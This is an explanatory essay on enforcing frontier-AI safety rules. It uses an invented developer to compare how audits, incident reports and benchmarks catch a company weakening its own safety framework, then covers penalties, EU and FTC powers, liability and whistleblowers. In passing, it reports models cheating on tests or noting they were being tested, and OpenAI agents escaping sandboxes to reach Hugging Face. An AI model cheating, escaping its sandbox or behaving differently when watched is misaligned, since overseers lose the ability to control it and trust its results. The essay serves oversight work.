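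The company should also give the regulator full logs of every attempt, including the model version, instructions, tools, token allowance, output and grade. A score counts every failure the same way, but the logs show whether the model tried and failed, refused, crashed or ran out of tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on TerminalBench, about a third of the attempts without feedback ended because the model ran out of tokens. Logs also show when a model cheated or mentioned that it was being tested. Some logs would contain dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon, so the regulator would need secure storage and staff cleared to read them.

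Companies should report every benchmark run, including runs on versions they never release. A regulator could enforce this by making them register each run before it starts, much as American law has required for many drug trials since 2007. The regulator also needs an independent count of runs to compare with the register. If the benchmark's owner hosts the test, the owner already has that count. If the company runs the test itself, an auditor can look for unregistered runs in its computing records. California's SB 53 requires only summaries of a company's assessments, so the state would probably need a new law, or the company's cooperation, to get those records and a complete list of runs.

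## Which tool catches which evasion, and what follows a bad result

Audits, incident reports and benchmarks have different weaknesses, which are easiest to compare by following one company as it tries to evade all three. Larkspur, an invented developer, has revenue of $2 billion a year. Under its safety framework, if amateurs using a new model can break into at least 30% of a set of practice hospital networks, Larkspur must delay the release until the model's filters withstand a week of attacks by experts. Amateurs using the newest model break into 36% of the networks, experts get past its filters in an afternoon, and the sales team has promised customers a launch next month.

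### Five ways to avoid one delay

Larkspur could escape its own rule in any of the ways that disclosure leaves open:

- drop the risk, by limiting the framework to cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight;
- raise the threshold to 40%;
- test the model again with one attempt and few tokens, which brings the score down to 18%;
- weaken the safeguard, so that the filters only have to stop ordinary users;
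- rewrite the promise to delay as a promise to "consider" delaying.

The table assumes better tools than any law now requires: an auditor who can read test logs and interview staff, a duty to report near misses, and a benchmark that a public body runs with hidden questions.

| Evasion | Disclosure: at release, or within 30 days of a change | Audit: up to a year later | Incident duty: days after Larkspur discovers a failure | Benchmark: before release | What still escapes |
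|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the risk | The new wording | Evidence that staff knew the model helped hackers | An attack using the model, if Larkspur hears of it | A score of 36%, whatever the framework covers | Risks that no benchmark covers |
| Raise the threshold | The new figure and a justification | Proof that staff saw the 36% score first | Nothing until an attack | A score above the public threshold | A public threshold that is itself too high |
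| Test weakly | A score of 18% | The earlier 36% result in the logs | Signs of greater ability, after an attack | A score near 36% | Abilities that the public testers also miss |
| Weaken the safeguard | The new wording | Records of the failed expert test | Jailbreaks that Larkspur notices | How much effort it takes to beat the filters | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Rewrite the promise | The new wording and a justification | The reasons staff gave in private | Nothing | The score, but no delay | An open and lawful retreat |

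Larkspur's best move is to amend the framework before it acts. An auditor who checked only compliance with the amended text might have to pass the company in all five cases, even the weak test, unless the framework fixed the number of attempts. An auditor with a wider mandate could report that the company moved the threshold a week after the 36% result. That would help readers judge the company's justification, though it wouldn't prove bad faith, since the old threshold may have been a mistake.

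The shared benchmark is the earliest of the three checks. Larkspur can't drop a risk, move a threshold or run too few attempts in a test that someone else owns. But a bad score doesn't delay a launch unless a law or contract requires the company to act on it.

The duty to report incidents usually takes effect last, and today's laws would delay it further. Suppose a criminal uses the released model to shut down a hospital's systems, and two patients die. Larkspur would probably not have to tell California, New York or Illinois, because nobody stole the model's weights, the model did not escape or deceive its developer, and a human directed the attack. If Larkspur had signed the EU's Code of Practice, it would have to report the deaths to the EU. Incident reports come late, but they reveal failures that neither the company nor its testers had imagined.

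An audit checks whether a claim is true, an incident report compares the claim with what happened, and a benchmark sets the standard of measurement. Larkspur could make any of these checks meaningless by controlling one part of it. If Larkspur writes the audit's criterion, the auditor will confirm that the company respects a 40% threshold. If it defines what counts as an incident, it can log a jailbreak as a customer complaint. If it sets the benchmark's conditions, the public score will also be 18%.

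### How the tools help one another

An incident gives auditors a question they might not have thought to ask. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a service that fetched software packages, so an auditor at any other developer should ask which services the developer's sandboxes can reach, and test them. A benchmark's owner could build the same flaw into a practice sandbox and count how often agents escape. The owner would need to vary the flaw, or models would soon learn that one.

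Outside reviews also uncover incidents. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR. And if a model scores 36% on a public benchmark where the developer reported 18%, an auditor knows which test logs to check first.

The laws make little use of these links. The audit clause in the Illinois Act covers the section on frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor can still examine incidents indirectly, because a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them. The Act also omits auditors from its list of those who may receive incident reports from state officials. A sensible amendment would give every auditor the list of incidents the company has reported, to compare with the company's internal logs.

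Using several tools helps less when they depend on the same evidence. If three checks each had a 50% chance of catching a problem and worked independently, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If all three relied on logs the company had failed to keep, they would all miss it.

### Penalties

The state laws don't penalise a company for a bad audit or a poor score alone. The California Legislature's *SB 53* penalises a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. New York penalises the same violations, and Illinois also penalises failing to have an audit. Larkspur could therefore lawfully drop the risk, raise the threshold or rewrite the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification. The Illinois auditor may recommend improvements, but the company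 doesn't have to make them.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in revenue | Power to order a safety fix | Power to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | None in the Act | None in the Act |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% | None expressly | None expressly |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% | None in the Act | None in the Act |
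| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% or slightly more | Yes | Yes, for models on the market |

The table uses $500 million because the states' heavier duties begin at that revenue. A company of that size takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. If the new model would add 10% to Larkspur's revenue, a month's delay would cost about $17 million, so even a guaranteed $1 million fine would hardly change its decision. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $60 million, which would outweigh the gain from avoiding the delay if the chance of paying it were above roughly 28%.

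Ten violations could bring fines of up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York or Illinois, but none of the three laws explains how to count violations. In Illinois, a company might pay no more for missing its first audit than for having one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* caps the fine for a first missed audit at $1 million, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least that much.

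Legislators considered higher penalties. California's bill once had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's original penalties were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In all three states, only large developers face these penalties, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident risks no fine under these acts.

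Audits could help most in enforcing the ban on false statements. Reporting 18% as the model's full ability when the logs contained a 36% result would probably be misleading. Larkspur would argue that it spoke reasonably and in good faith, but that would be much harder to defend if an auditor told the company in March that the figure was wrong and the company repeated it in June. The ban also perversely favours companies that make few precise claims, because they have little to be wrong about.

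### Who can order a fix or stop a release

None of the three state acts expressly empowers an official to make a company repair or withdraw a dangerous model. New York and Illinois come closest. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to build or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and Illinois has copied this rule. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom proposed in November would give California such a power.

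On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and then request measures (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, those measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses such a request.

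The Commission can also ask for safeguards, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level. The article's separate clause on ordering compliance refers to the documentation duties for all general-purpose models, but not the extra safety duties for the riskiest ones. The Commission would therefore probably have to evaluate Larkspur's model before it could make the company strengthen its filters. It would be quicker for Larkspur to offer a fix during talks, which the Commission could then make binding. It is less clear whether any of these powers apply to a model that only the company's staff use.

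Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for withholding information, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That seems to be a mistake, since Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the 3% ceiling to incorrect or missing information as well. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each formal request to state a deadline and the possible fines.

It is unclear whether the AI Office can use these powers well. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small, and cites a recommendation that it and related supervisory work grow to at least 160 staff by 2030. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened several cases quickly but imposed no fines from them in the first year. Its current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may also produce no fines in its first year.

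### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In the United States, the most active federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had begun an inquiry into both companies that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

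If a company told customers that its safeguards worked and its own records show otherwise, the FTC can treat that as deception under its existing general powers, without a new AI law. It usually cannot use those powers to fine a company for a first offence, but it can impose an order and seek large penalties if the company breaks it. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order that required outside assessments of its privacy programme for 20 years, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

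Audits, incident reports and benchmark logs would all give the FTC better evidence for deception cases. But deception law punishes companies for not doing what they say, so it is little help when a company openly lowers its standards.

### When federal rules can replace state ones

The federal government may still write its own standard, and the three state laws differ in how much that standard could replace. In California and New York, it could replace only the duty to report incidents, and New York would also require copies of the reports a company sends to federal officials. In Illinois, it could replace the whole Act, but only if it required independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting, even though the Act's own audit clause doesn't clearly cover incident reporting.

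A company that chooses the federal standard and then falls short of it breaks state law. The law firm Akerman notes that Illinois might therefore enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce. The states can designate guidance as well as laws, so a company could turn voluntary guidance into a binding duty by choosing it. This arrangement would end if Congress overrode the state laws, as the FRONTIER Act would.

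Courts could also strike down these laws. Akerman expected challenges to the Illinois law over free speech, vague wording and interference with interstate commerce. It thought the law would probably survive, partly because it requires companies to describe their own procedures and doesn't tell them what their models should say. A law that let a state order changes to a model might be harder to defend.

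### Objections to the whole package

A clean report can do harm if people rely on it too much. Facebook's outside assessor, PwC, found its privacy controls sufficiently effective for a period that ended in early 2017. During that period Facebook had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident.

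How much a clean report should reassure customers depends on how thorough the audit was. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious hidden flaw. A thorough audit finds 12 of them and raises no false alarms, so 8 of the 88 companies that pass are flawed, or 9%. A shallow audit finds only 4, so 16 of the 96 that pass are flawed, or 17%. Now suppose customers rely twice as much on a company that passes, and harm grows in proportion. After the thorough audit, the expected harm from a company that passes is slightly lower than before anyone checked (2 × 9% = 18%, against 20%). After the shallow audit, it is two-thirds higher than before anyone checked (2 × 17%, or about 33%). This is a good argument for printing the assurance level on the first page of every report, and for not calling a shallow review an audit.

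The burden on small companies is easier to limit. Akerman estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen developers. But New York and Illinois charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of running their laws, without explaining how the shares are calculated. If officials split the bill equally, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay as much as one with $50 billion. Big customers may also start demanding audits from suppliers that no law covers. A $300,000 review would take 3% of revenue from a start-up earning $10 million, compared with 0.06% from a company earning $500 million, the smallest that the states count as large. Customers could reasonably accept the audit of the underlying model and ask the start-up only about what it has added.

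Critics also worry that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, but Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, opposed it as "all liability and no standards". Because the rules exempt small companies, big ones are unlikely to be backing them to impose costs that small rivals can't afford. They could more plausibly gain influence through the standards, since they help to write benchmarks, choose their own auditors and set the "industry-consensus best practices" that frameworks must address.

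Finally, measuring some risks draws effort away from the rest. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks can make the overall result worse. If regulators' benchmarks cover hacking but not emotional dependence on chatbots, Larkspur has reason to move its researchers from the second problem to the first. Regulators probably can't eliminate this distortion, but they can reduce it by changing some benchmark tasks every year and letting auditors choose what to examine in part of each audit. The distortion is still worth accepting for the gravest risks, where the alternative is to let each company choose its own measure.

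### Liability, licensing and whistleblowers

Unlike audits and benchmarks, legal liability can compensate victims, and the amount grows with the harm. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their AI acts, and California leaves penalties to its attorney general, but all three preserve other legal claims. Akerman considers it an open question whether plaintiffs could use a violation to support a claim under consumer protection law.

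Liability also offers some protection against a weak industry standard. Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat owner for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer could likewise be found negligent even if it followed common practice among its competitors.

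Liability applies only after the harm is done, and a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $20 billion caused $200 billion in damage, its victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses. Kierans and colleagues suggest capping liability for developers that earn a federal safety certificate, as American law caps it for nuclear operators. This would encourage companies to seek certification, but someone else would bear the losses above the cap.

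Insurance could impose some of the cost earlier. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that when insurers price risk carefully, understating it becomes less attractive. Its example is commercial landlords who fitted new roofs to reduce their premiums. Insurers know a great deal about roofs, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to price from. A fault in one widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Audits and incident reports would give insurers some of the data they lack.

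Licensing would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would need permission before training or releasing a model. Larkspur could not release a model first and defend it afterward. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, urged the government in its *Recommendations* (2024) to consider requiring certification before release for some high-risk systems. It also wrote that independent audits do not make inspection by regulators less important. A licensing office would still need a standard for granting or refusing licenses, and would face intense pressure over every delay. It would have to rely on audits and benchmarks for evidence, so licensing would mainly add the power to refuse permission rather than a new way to gather information.

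Whistleblowers are the best defence against deliberate concealment. If Larkspur deleted the 36% result before the auditor arrived, an engineer who saw it might be the only remaining source. Under California law, an employee who faces retaliation has to show only that reporting probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can award legal fees and temporarily block the retaliation, and must consider whether failing to act would deter colleagues from speaking up.

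Staff not covered by these special protections have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If Larkspur had hired outside experts to attack its filters, the Act would not protect the people who got through them in an afternoon.
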